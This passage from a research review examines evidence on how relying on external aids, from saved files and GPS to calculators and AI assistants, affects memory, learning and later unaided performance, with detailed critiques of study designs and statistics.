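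These failures cast doubt on the idea that hard questions make people think of the internet. They don't bear on the finding that people remember less of what they expect to be saved. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) replicated that finding in two experiments, but only when a practice round had shown people that saving worked. People who have seen a computer lose their files apparently keep memorising.

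Gong and Yang (2024), in the meta-analysis *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 people, and report a moderate average effect. But they counted very different things as Google effects. The group of studies with the largest clearly positive average, 0.91 SD, measured "cognitive self-esteem", people's confidence in their own intelligence and memory. Another group, labelled "cognitive load", averages 0.73 SD and combines Sparrow's work with a study of whether having a smartphone at hand disturbs working memory and another on smartphone-based memory training for older people. Single effects range from −0.85 to 4.38 SD. An effect of 4.38 SD would mean that the two groups hardly overlapped, which is implausible for a habit like searching the web. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much people forget because they can look things up.

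### Saving one thing to learn another

Forgetting what one has saved can be useful. Storm and Stone (2015) gave students two word lists to learn. In half the rounds, the students saved the first list before studying the second, knowing they could look at the first list again. They remembered more words from the second list in those rounds. The benefit disappeared when the lists were too short to interfere with each other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, it also disappeared when students heard that the saved file might not be accessible.

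The same thing happens on paper. In *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world* (Flusberg and Ramos, 2018), 50 students studied a printed list of ten words for 20 seconds, either put it in a folder or shredded it, and then studied a second list. On average they recalled 3.9 words of the second list after saving the first and 3.3 after shredding it. The students' note-taking habits made no difference.

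The gain from saving and the loss in the Google experiments have the same cause. A student who trusts the folder to keep the first list stops rehearsing it, so she remembers less of it but has more capacity to learn the second. Whether she ends up knowing less overall depends on how she uses that capacity, so a test of only the saved material will always make the aid look harmful.

### Satellite navigation

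Studies of satellite navigation test long-term effects more directly, because people use it for years. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used satellite navigation in their lives, then tested how well they could find their way without it in virtual environments. Those who had used it more had worse spatial memory. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime showed a greater decline in spatial memory.

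This is one of the few studies of an everyday aid to measure the same people twice, but it did so with only 13. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. The study could therefore detect only a strong link, and any link it detected is likely to look stronger than it is. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with drivers who are losing their sense of place turning to the device more often. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not why heavy users relied on the device. That weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because people don't always notice a gradual decline.

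A meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), *GPS use and navigation ability*, finds a weaker pattern across more studies. People who use satellite navigation more tend to know their surroundings less well and to rate their own sense of direction lower, but the link with how well they find their way is not statistically reliable. A driver who follows spoken instructions pays less attention to the streets, so he probably learns them less well than someone reading a map. That does not mean he has become worse at learning new towns, and only the retest of 13 drivers provides direct evidence on that question.

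### Calculators in school

The longest research record concerns calculators in mathematics lessons. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 research reports. In most school years, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade (about nine or ten years old), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington (2003) later combined 54 studies. Pupils improved in both calculation and problem solving when they could use calculators in tests as well as lessons. Results were mixed when calculators were not allowed in tests, but using them in lessons had not held back pupils' mathematical skills.

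This is good evidence against the fear that calculators leave children unable to do arithmetic themselves. But the pupils in Hembree and Dessart's favourable result also had ordinary lessons, which may have kept up their practice by hand. The fourth-grade exception fits this explanation, since children of that age are still learning written arithmetic, though a single exception among so many school years could also be chance. Both meta-analyses cover school pupils, so they cannot show how well adults who have used calculators throughout their working lives can still do long division.

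### Did anyone measure executive control?

The copying, typing and word-list experiments tested how well people remembered stored content, and the studies of maps, driving and school mathematics tested specific skills. None was designed to test whether using the aid changes executive control, and none used a test such as Raven's Matrices to check whether reasoning had declined.

A few studies did measure working memory for other reasons. Grinschgl and colleagues gave their students two such tests after the copying task, to check that the groups had similar abilities. In one, students rebuilt patterns of coloured squares, and in the other they repeated a sequence of locations. Students who had offloaded more scored 3.84 and 4.76, and the others scored 3.89 and 4.73. These results were more than five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. So an hour of relying more on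 the screen had no detectable effect on working memory. But both groups had offloaded to some extent, and the tests mainly require short-term storage, which Diamond does not count as working memory. Florean and colleagues used a more demanding task at the end of their first experiment, which combines storage with judgements about symmetry. The groups trained with and without the pen did not differ reliably on it.

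In one randomised trial cited by Gong and Yang, Slegers and colleagues (2009) taught healthy older people with no internet experience to use a computer and the internet. They tested general mental abilities directly and found no effect, good or bad. But learning to use a computer is itself mental exercise, so the trial cannot show what happens to people who stop doing a task they used to do themselves.

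## What happens to unaided reasoning after a short spell of AI help?

A pocket calculator only does the arithmetic, but an AI assistant can also read the question, choose the method and write the answer, so its user may hand over the reasoning too. Researchers have therefore begun to run randomised trials in which people work with an assistant for a short time and then without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats it as settled that people do better while they have the help. Researchers know much less about what people can do afterwards. The experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants, and the records of AI use that cover millions of interactions do not measure learning.

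### Fractions and reading questions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. In every experiment, they randomly assigned some participants a GPT-5-based assistant, which appeared in a sidebar during a series of practice problems. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. The researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

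Two of the experiments used fraction problems ranging from 3/5 + 1/4 to (1/2 × 3/5) + (2/3 × 3/4). The assistant already had the solution to each, so a participant who typed "answer?" got it immediately. The third experiment used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video-game tournaments count as sport, and asked how one writer would respond to the other.

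The table gives the results for the three unaided problems, with the AI group first and the control group second. The last column is what remains after subtracting solved and skipped problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 23% / 15% |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 19% / 16% |
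| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 16% / 10% |

The first fractions experiment has the largest gap and deserves the least trust. Liu and colleagues left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to make sure that everyone who remained could do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. If the people left out would have solved one unaided problem in ten, including them would lower the control group's average from 74 to about 57 per cent and the AI group's from 57 to about 56, and the gap would almost disappear.

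Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and their repeat experiment largely fixes it. Everyone first solved three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used those answers to decide whom to exclude. They lost 11.7 per cent of the AI group and 12.9 per cent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions and removed it before the test, so that both groups had something taken away. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (0.20 SD), or about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people in the AI group. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.019), and it was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems.

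The evidence that people gave up more often is weaker. In the repeat, the AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent. If the assistant had no effect on skipping, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four (P = 0.239). The difference in the reading experiment was clearer (P = 0.008), though that experiment had only 168 participants. In all three experiments, extra skips account for only about half of the gap in solved problems, and wrong answers account for the rest.

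After the repeat, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of the 308 people, 189 had mainly asked for answers, 82 had asked for hints or explanations, and 37 said they had not used it. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the unaided problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as the control group.

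Participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are safe and answers do harm. The 37 who ignored it practised without AI, much as the control group did, yet they solved 89 per cent of the unaided problems, 12 points more than the control group. This was probably mostly because they were more able or more willing to work. Their lead is as large as the gap between the control group and the people who took answers, so the same kind of difference could explain that gap too. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those were too few and too easy to reveal small differences between people.

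### Learning new material with an assistant

Most adults were taught fractions at school, so practice mainly refreshed what they knew, whereas pupils in a maths lesson are learning something new. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand such pupils at secondary schools in Turkey. During practice, some pupils had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the solution. A control group had no AI.

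Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group. A teacher relying on homework marks would have misjudged both groups, since even the tutor group had not learned measurably more than the control group. The trial also shows that losing an assistant does not by itself make people do badly, since the tutor group lost theirs too.

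Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

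The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 SD, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, which implies a slightly larger gap. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, describes the participants in *AI assistance coding skills* as mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. The control group did better at every level of experience.

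Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people, four in each of three patterns, relied on the assistant to write or repair the code, and the average quiz scores for these patterns ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. The other twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and the averages for their three patterns ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. The 86 per cent average comes from two people, who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood what it had written. These groups are very small, and as in the fractions experiment, people chose their own way of working.

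In one pilot study for this trial, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25 per cent still did despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record screens. The same problem affects other online research. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked their online participants not to use AI when it was off limits. If some used it secretly, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on who cheated and when.

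All of these tests came soon after the practice. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a trial with a longer delay, in which 120 business students at a Brazilian university studied concepts in artificial intelligence, either with unrestricted use of ChatGPT or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5 per cent and the others 68.5 per cent, a gap of 0.68 SD. Only 85 of the 120 took the test, and if the missing students differed between the groups, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Still, this trial is the best evidence here that the disadvantage can outlast the day of study.

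### A trial in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Proctors watched both groups, and about 70 per cent of the students allowed to use AI did so. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later they returned for an unannounced second test and essay, also without help.

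On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they still scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher than the control group, which averaged 50.0 per cent. Their unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 SD. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

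The result a week later is less certain than the immediate one. Its P value is 0.068, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the P value for the essays is 0.083. The estimate also fell between drafts, from 5.1 points (76 per cent of the immediate gain) in Contractor and Reyes's July 2026 version to 3.9 points (54 per cent) in the October one. The first test has a different weakness, because students in the AI group broke its rules more often. When the researchers left out everyone who admitted doing so, the immediate gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so cheating on it cannot explain why the AI group was still ahead.

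This trial differs from the others in ways that could explain its result. Everyone had the same 35 minutes, so students could not use AI to finish early and study less. They earned lottery tickets for right answers, whereas participants in the fractions experiments earned nothing extra. Most of those who used AI had it explain things. Contractor and Reyes read the chat records and classed 61 per cent of the AI users as working with the assistant, 27 per cent as mixing that with delegation, and 9 per cent as leaving the work to it. In the first session, the few students in the last group handed in essays 1.50 SD better than the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control group's.

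Students chose how to use AI here too, but other trials have assigned this at random. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some users of an AI tool to do more of the thinking themselves, for example by having the tool withhold answers or by making pupils take notes. In four of the six, including the one in Turkey, those users did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference. This is stronger evidence that taking answers from AI reduces learning than any comparison between people who chose to take them and people who didn't.

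Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies of AI and learning, so trials that find harm are not typical. Many of these studies, though, tested specially designed tutors, which behave differently from an ordinary chatbot. A meta-analysis by Wang and Fan (2025) reported a much larger average gain of 0.87 SD, but that figure is no longer usable because the journal retracted the paper in April 2026 over discrepancies that undermined its analysis.

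### Brain activity and "cognitive debt"

The best-known study of AI and thinking, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is smaller. Its 54 participants wrote essays in three sessions over several months, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without tools. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT.

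Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, then calculated connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked. They reported that connectivity was strongest in people without tools, weaker in people with a search engine and weakest in people with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they wrote without help in the fourth session, their connectivity was reduced in two frequency ranges, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that these participants were under-engaged.

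Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, give several reasons for caution. They calculate that a study of this kind needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and the fourth session had 18. The analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the original paper doesn't say clearly how it corrected for them. Without a correction, about 50 in every 1,000 tests would look significant even if there were no real differences. The original paper also reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places.

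Some results don't fit the idea that more help means less thinking. People with a search engine quoted their essays as well as people without tools. In one frequency range, Stanković and colleagues count more strong connections among ChatGPT users than among people without tools. The quoting test is also weak evidence about learning, since people had to recite a sentence, not explain their argument. Someone who pasted in a paragraph will find it harder to recite than someone who composed it.

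Only the fourth session of the study examined what happens after the tool is gone, and its design makes the results hard to interpret. The former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the study, while the people without tools had already written three. The returning participants also wrote on topics they had seen before, and no group kept its old tool on a familiar topic. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of having used ChatGPT from the effects of practice and familiarity.

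Even a faultless recording would not show damage, because low activity during a task may only reflect less effort at that moment. Stanković and colleagues point out that it may also reflect a change of strategy or shifts in attention. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test the same people before they took up AI and again after a long break from it.

Kosmyna agrees about the limits, telling Scientific American in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that the study cannot show whether habitual use changes people's thinking in the long term. In the *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to use words such as "harm", "damage" and "dumb". But the study's subtitle refers to the "accumulation of cognitive debt", and readers could reasonably take a debt to be something that builds up and must be repaid.

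The metaphor comes from Cunningham, who in 1992 used "debt" for the trouble programmers have later when they release immature code to save time (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). "Cognitive debt" has since acquired further meanings. Storey, a software researcher, uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of the system it is building. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate become less able to work alone and so delegate more. This resembles the loop of low confidence, delegation and lost practice, but the paper offers the cycle only as a possibility raised by its findings.

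### Less learned, less effort or less ability

A person who does worse without a tool than with it may not have changed. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues followed 61 college students who did creative tasks with ChatGPT in a seven-day experiment. Once the students lost access to the tool, their creative performance returned to its starting level and was still there after 30 days, although their ideas remained more alike. The gap that needs explaining is the one between former users and similar people who never had the tool.

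Such a gap has three possible explanations, each of which makes different predictions. The AI users may have learned less because they weren't practising while the others were. They may be trying less hard on the test, because unaided work now seems tedious or because the reward doesn't seem worth the effort, as the expected value of control theory would suggest. Or they may have lost an ability they had before.

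| If researchers... | Learned less | Less effort | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay for right answers on the unaided test | gap stays | gap shrinks | gap stays |
| compare AI users with their own earlier scores on equally hard problems | no fall | fall | fall |
| test again after weeks without AI | gap stays for that material | gap probably closes | gap stays |
| test a skill that neither group practised | no gap | gap possible | gap, if the ability is general |

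The programming trial can't show a loss of ability because none of its participants knew Trio beforehand. They either learned less about Trio or tried less hard on the quiz. Barcaui's students were also studying course material, and they had probably learned less or forgotten more, since a temporary reluctance to work without ChatGPT is unlikely to explain their results after 45 days. The same is probably true of the Turkish pupils. If losing an assistant had simply discouraged them, the pupils who used the tutor should have done worse too, although they may have been less disappointed to lose a tool that withholds answers.

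The fractions experiments are harder to interpret because the participants already had some of the skill. Lower effort is a plausible explanation, since participants gained nothing by answering correctly and the AI group skipped somewhat more problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. Less learning is also plausible, because the control group had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems by hand, which would help anyone whose school maths was rusty. One of the three test problems was also identical to a practice problem.

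In the repeat, people who had taken answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the easy problems at the start, while the control group's score hardly changed. This looks like a loss of ability, but missed practice could also explain it. The problems at the start each took a single step, while two of the three on the test took more, and people who had not practised the harder kind could do worse on them without having lost anything. A skill learned over years at school also seems unlikely to decay in a quarter of an hour, so a trial that short can detect missed practice or a drop in willingness, but not an ability weakened by disuse.

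*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) comes closer to separating the explanations. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability at the start and end. People who did more of the reasoning themselves while the AI was available gained more ability, which fits the view that delegation reduced learning. Participants again partly chose how much to reason alone, although the researchers varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when it was lower. Scores with the AI also overestimated how well people who had asked for help would do without it.

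None of the trials with fractions, reading questions, programming or undergraduate study topics tested general capacity with a task such as the Stroop task or Raven's Matrices. The reading questions come closest, because they require people to follow an argument and judge a reply to it. But the three test questions were the same type as the five practice questions, so people who had practised on their own had an advantage on the test that may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

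## What happens over months and years of AI use?

Few studies follow AI users for months or years, long enough for an ability to weaken through disuse. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, cites Stanford researchers who looked at more than 800 studies of AI in education and found credible causal evidence in only 20. Randomised trials rarely run for years, so researchers study long-term effects by comparing people who took up AI with people who didn't, or tasks that AI does easily with tasks it does badly.

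### Thirty months in a Chinese county

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used school records from a county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about nine in ten of those enrolled, when they had first used generative AI. The researchers matched the answers with up to 30 months of marks from monthly closed-book exams. They also had homework marks, the time between opening and submitting each assignment, and results from the Zhongkao and the Gaokao, the high-stakes exams for entry to senior high school and university. Hardly any pupils used AI in September 2022, when the records begin, and about 80 per cent said they had used it by June 2025. Pupils chose their own tools, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

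The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = (change in marks of pupils who started using AI) − (change over the same months in marks of pupils who never did)

Suppose a pupil scores 100 in her last exam before she starts using AI and 81 six months later, while comparable pupils who never use AI go from 100 to 101. Her marks fell by 19 and theirs rose by 1, so the estimated effect is −20. Because the method compares changes in marks, it doesn't matter whether users were stronger or weaker pupils to begin with. It assumes that without AI both groups' marks would have moved in parallel. They did so in the ten months before pupils started using it, when the groups' average exam marks differed by only about 0.2 per cent.

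The table gives the estimated effects as percentages of the average among pupils not using AI.

| Outcome | Pupils | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per assignment | 6 to 10 months after starting | 19 minutes less (from 64) |
| Monthly exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% |
| Zhongkao and Gaokao | all users | −7% |
| Zhongkao | started at least two years earlier | −24% |
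| Gaokao | started at least two years earlier | −18% |

The 24 per cent fall in overall performance that Riley reports for the senior high school entrance exam applies only to pupils who said they had started using AI at least two years earlier. The average user's performance fell by 7 per cent, or by 5 to 6 per cent in a simpler comparison of users and non-users.

Losses in the monthly exams reached their full size after about six months, while losses in the entrance exams took about two years. This is probably because monthly exams test recent lessons and entrance exams cover several years of them. For example, a pupil who began using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the Zhongkao syllabus without it. Pupils sit each entrance exam only once, so the two-year build-up comes from comparing pupils who started using AI early with pupils who started late, not from tracking the same pupils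 over time.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades at a large research university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades in courses with a lot of writing or coding rose by 13 percentage points, and the rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. Like the Chinese homework marks, these grades partly measure what students can do with AI.

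### Pupils who rushed their homework

Pupils without AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer got better marks on both homework and exams. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished in under 50 minutes and 50 per cent in under 45. Their homework marks were high, about what AI tools score on similar questions, but their exam marks were very low.

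Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework. They got better homework marks than non-users who spent the same time, which suggests that they did use AI, but the two groups' exam marks were about the same. These users' marks before AI had been close to average, so they were not simply the best pupils. This fits Contractor and Reyes's trial, in which every student had 35 minutes and those with AI learned more. AI seems to do much less harm to learning when users spend as much time as non-users.

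It is unclear whether making pupils spend longer on homework would restore their marks. Those who kept working for an hour may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI, so Strömberg and colleagues do not treat the link between homework time and exam marks as causal.

The time saved also looks too small to explain the loss. Pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 per cent of their study time, yet their exam marks fell by 20 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that an hour of solving problems teaches more than an hour of most other study. They also suspect that pupils who rush weekend homework delegate other schoolwork, and that pupils who haven't practised the last lesson get less out of the next one. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not measure any of them.

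Pupils who used AI more lost more in monthly exams. Those who reported up to one hour of use a week lost 5 per cent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 per cent. Pupils in the top third before AI lost 24 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the bottom third. One would expect stronger pupils to lose more if the loss came from missed practice and they had been benefiting most from practice.

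### How large is 1.4 SD?

The 20 per cent fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 SD. If marks follow a bell curve, the average AI user would outscore only about 8 per cent of similar pupils who don't use AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this effect extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with the 0.31 SD gain from AI tutoring in a leading study in Nigeria.

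Part of the size comes from the unit. The 1.4 SD refers to a pupil's average over seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less from pupil to pupil than marks in one subject do, because a good mark in history can offset a bad one in physics. The spread is about 26 points in mathematics but only about 14 for the average. Dividing a similar loss by a larger spread gives a smaller effect:

mathematics: 22 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.84 SD; average of all subjects: 20 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.4 SD

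Most other studies test a single subject, so 0.84 SD is the fairer figure to compare with their results. The gap is still large, since the average user would do better than only about 20 per cent of similar non-users in mathematics.

It is odd that averaging seven subjects halves the spread, because that can happen only if marks in different subjects are barely correlated. The spreads that Strömberg and colleagues report imply a typical correlation below 0.2, yet pupils who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics and English too. With a more ordinary correlation of 0.6, averaging would shrink the spread by only about a fifth, and the same 20-point loss would be roughly 0.85 SD. The entrance exams, which outside experts set and mark, show the same pattern. There may be a harmless explanation, but the researchers should supply one before anyone relies on the SD figures.

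### Recalled dates, chosen tools and a shrinking loss

The comparison depends on pupils' memory of the month they started using AI, sometimes more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if pupils had named too late a month, their marks would have started to fall before that month, and the marks didn't. Naming too early a month would make the fall look slower without changing its final size.

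This defence doesn't apply to the earliest users. Among pupils who said they began around September 2022, marks had already fallen by about 25 per cent by early 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and pupils in mainland China could reach it only by getting round a block. Doubao didn't appear until August 2023. It is hard to see which tool could have caused such a large loss that winter, especially when the loss normally takes six months to build up. These pupils may have meant another homework app, or something else may have lowered their marks. The same problem affects the entrance exam results, because the losses of 18 and 24 per cent come from pupils who say they started by June 2023, when few used AI.

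Pupils also chose whether and when to start using AI. Users and never-users had similar backgrounds and earlier marks, but an event in a pupil's life could have prompted both the AI use and the fall in marks. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere, since children left behind do much worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that marks hardly ever fall this much without AI use, as only five non-users in the sample had a fall of more than 20 per cent over six months. Any common family crisis with so strong an effect would also have shown up among non-users in 2022 and 2023, when they were the majority. Demombynes accepts that such events cannot be the whole explanation, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than published.

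Because teachers might have changed their exams as AI spread, the researchers looked at county-wide exams, in which pupils at different schools answer the same questions. They found a loss of 23 per cent.

Among pupils who had used AI for five months, the loss shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent in June 2025. It shrank in much the same way among pupils who said they had started in October 2022, so the change doesn't come from a different kind of pupil taking up AI. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils or teachers are adapting.

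### Word problems against graphs

Surveys also miss some AI use because people hide it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work clearly showed AI use denied it. If some of the Chinese "never-users" were hiding their use, the loss would look smaller than it was.

Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, instead of asking students about their AI use. They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students use AI to skip the work, time spent on word problems should fall, while time spent on graph problems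 should stay the same.

In 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 26.9 per cent among college students over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 9.0 per cent among middle-school pupils and hardly changed in the fifth grade. Younger children are more closely supervised and have less access to chatbots, so this age pattern also points to AI.

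A separate set of 12.2 million answers comes from a placement test that American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Some students took it at home and others under supervision. At home, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6 per cent relative to graph problems. Under supervision it did not change, give or take about 3 per cent, so students had not become faster at word problems in general. There is also no sign that students working without AI gave up on word problems sooner than before, a concern raised by the short experiments on persistence.

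Rismanchian and colleagues measured what students had retained by looking at supervised retakes of the test, which normally followed a period of practice on the platform. They used the questions that the test assigns at random, about one in thirty. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from odds of 4 to 1, or 80 right answers out of 100, to 3 to 1, or 75. The plausible range is a fall of 2 to 44 per cent, so the same student might now get anywhere from 69 to almost 80.

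In FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the reporter Jill Barshay describes the change as a fall from about 80 to about 60 per cent correct and equates this with the estimated 25 per cent fall. But a fall from 80 to 60 per cent would cut the odds of a correct answer from 4 to 1.5, or by more than 60 per cent. The figure of 60 per cent correct may come from raw yearly averages, which, unlike the estimate, do not adjust for differences between questions and quarters.

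The range is wide because this result is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions. The researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times and found an effect at least as large in 5.6 per cent of the shuffles. When they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7 per cent. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

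At home, the odds of a right answer to a word problem rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain both this rise and the fall under supervision. But the two could have different causes: students might be using AI in the test at home and also reading less well than students did a few years ago. Weaker reading would lower their performance on word problems but have little effect on graph problems. AI remains the likelier explanation, because the two kinds of question followed the same trend until ChatGPT appeared, so the decline in reading would have had to begin at around the same time.

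The researchers also did not observe students using AI. The study-time records and the test results come from different groups of students, so no one can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later answered incorrectly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS.

### Experienced doctors without their tool

Pupils with low marks may never have learned the skill being tested, so evidence of decline has to come from adults who already had a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks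 suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, or about a fifth of the original rate.

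The doctors may have been busier after the AI tool arrived, because the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the tool arrived. If the only change had been that doctors worked less well without AI, we would expect their rate with it to match the old one. The doctors may have become less attentive both with and without AI, but it is also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time.

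Even if AI caused the fall, doctors who had done 2,000 examinations probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. It seems more likely that they got into the habit of searching less carefully because the software usually points things out. Researchers could test the two explanations by retesting the doctors after several months without AI, or by looking more closely at how long they spent searching. Either way, the study covered one specific skill and did not test the doctors' executive control or reasoning.

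Rismanchian told Barshay that he had a similar experience. After several months of using ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers, he felt that he could no longer write, so he stopped using it for writing, though he still uses it for coding. Many people worry about this, but he was judging his own ability, as were the Korean patients who complained about their memory. He may have lost confidence, or patience with a slow first draft, rather than skill.

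### Missing knowledge or weaker capacity?

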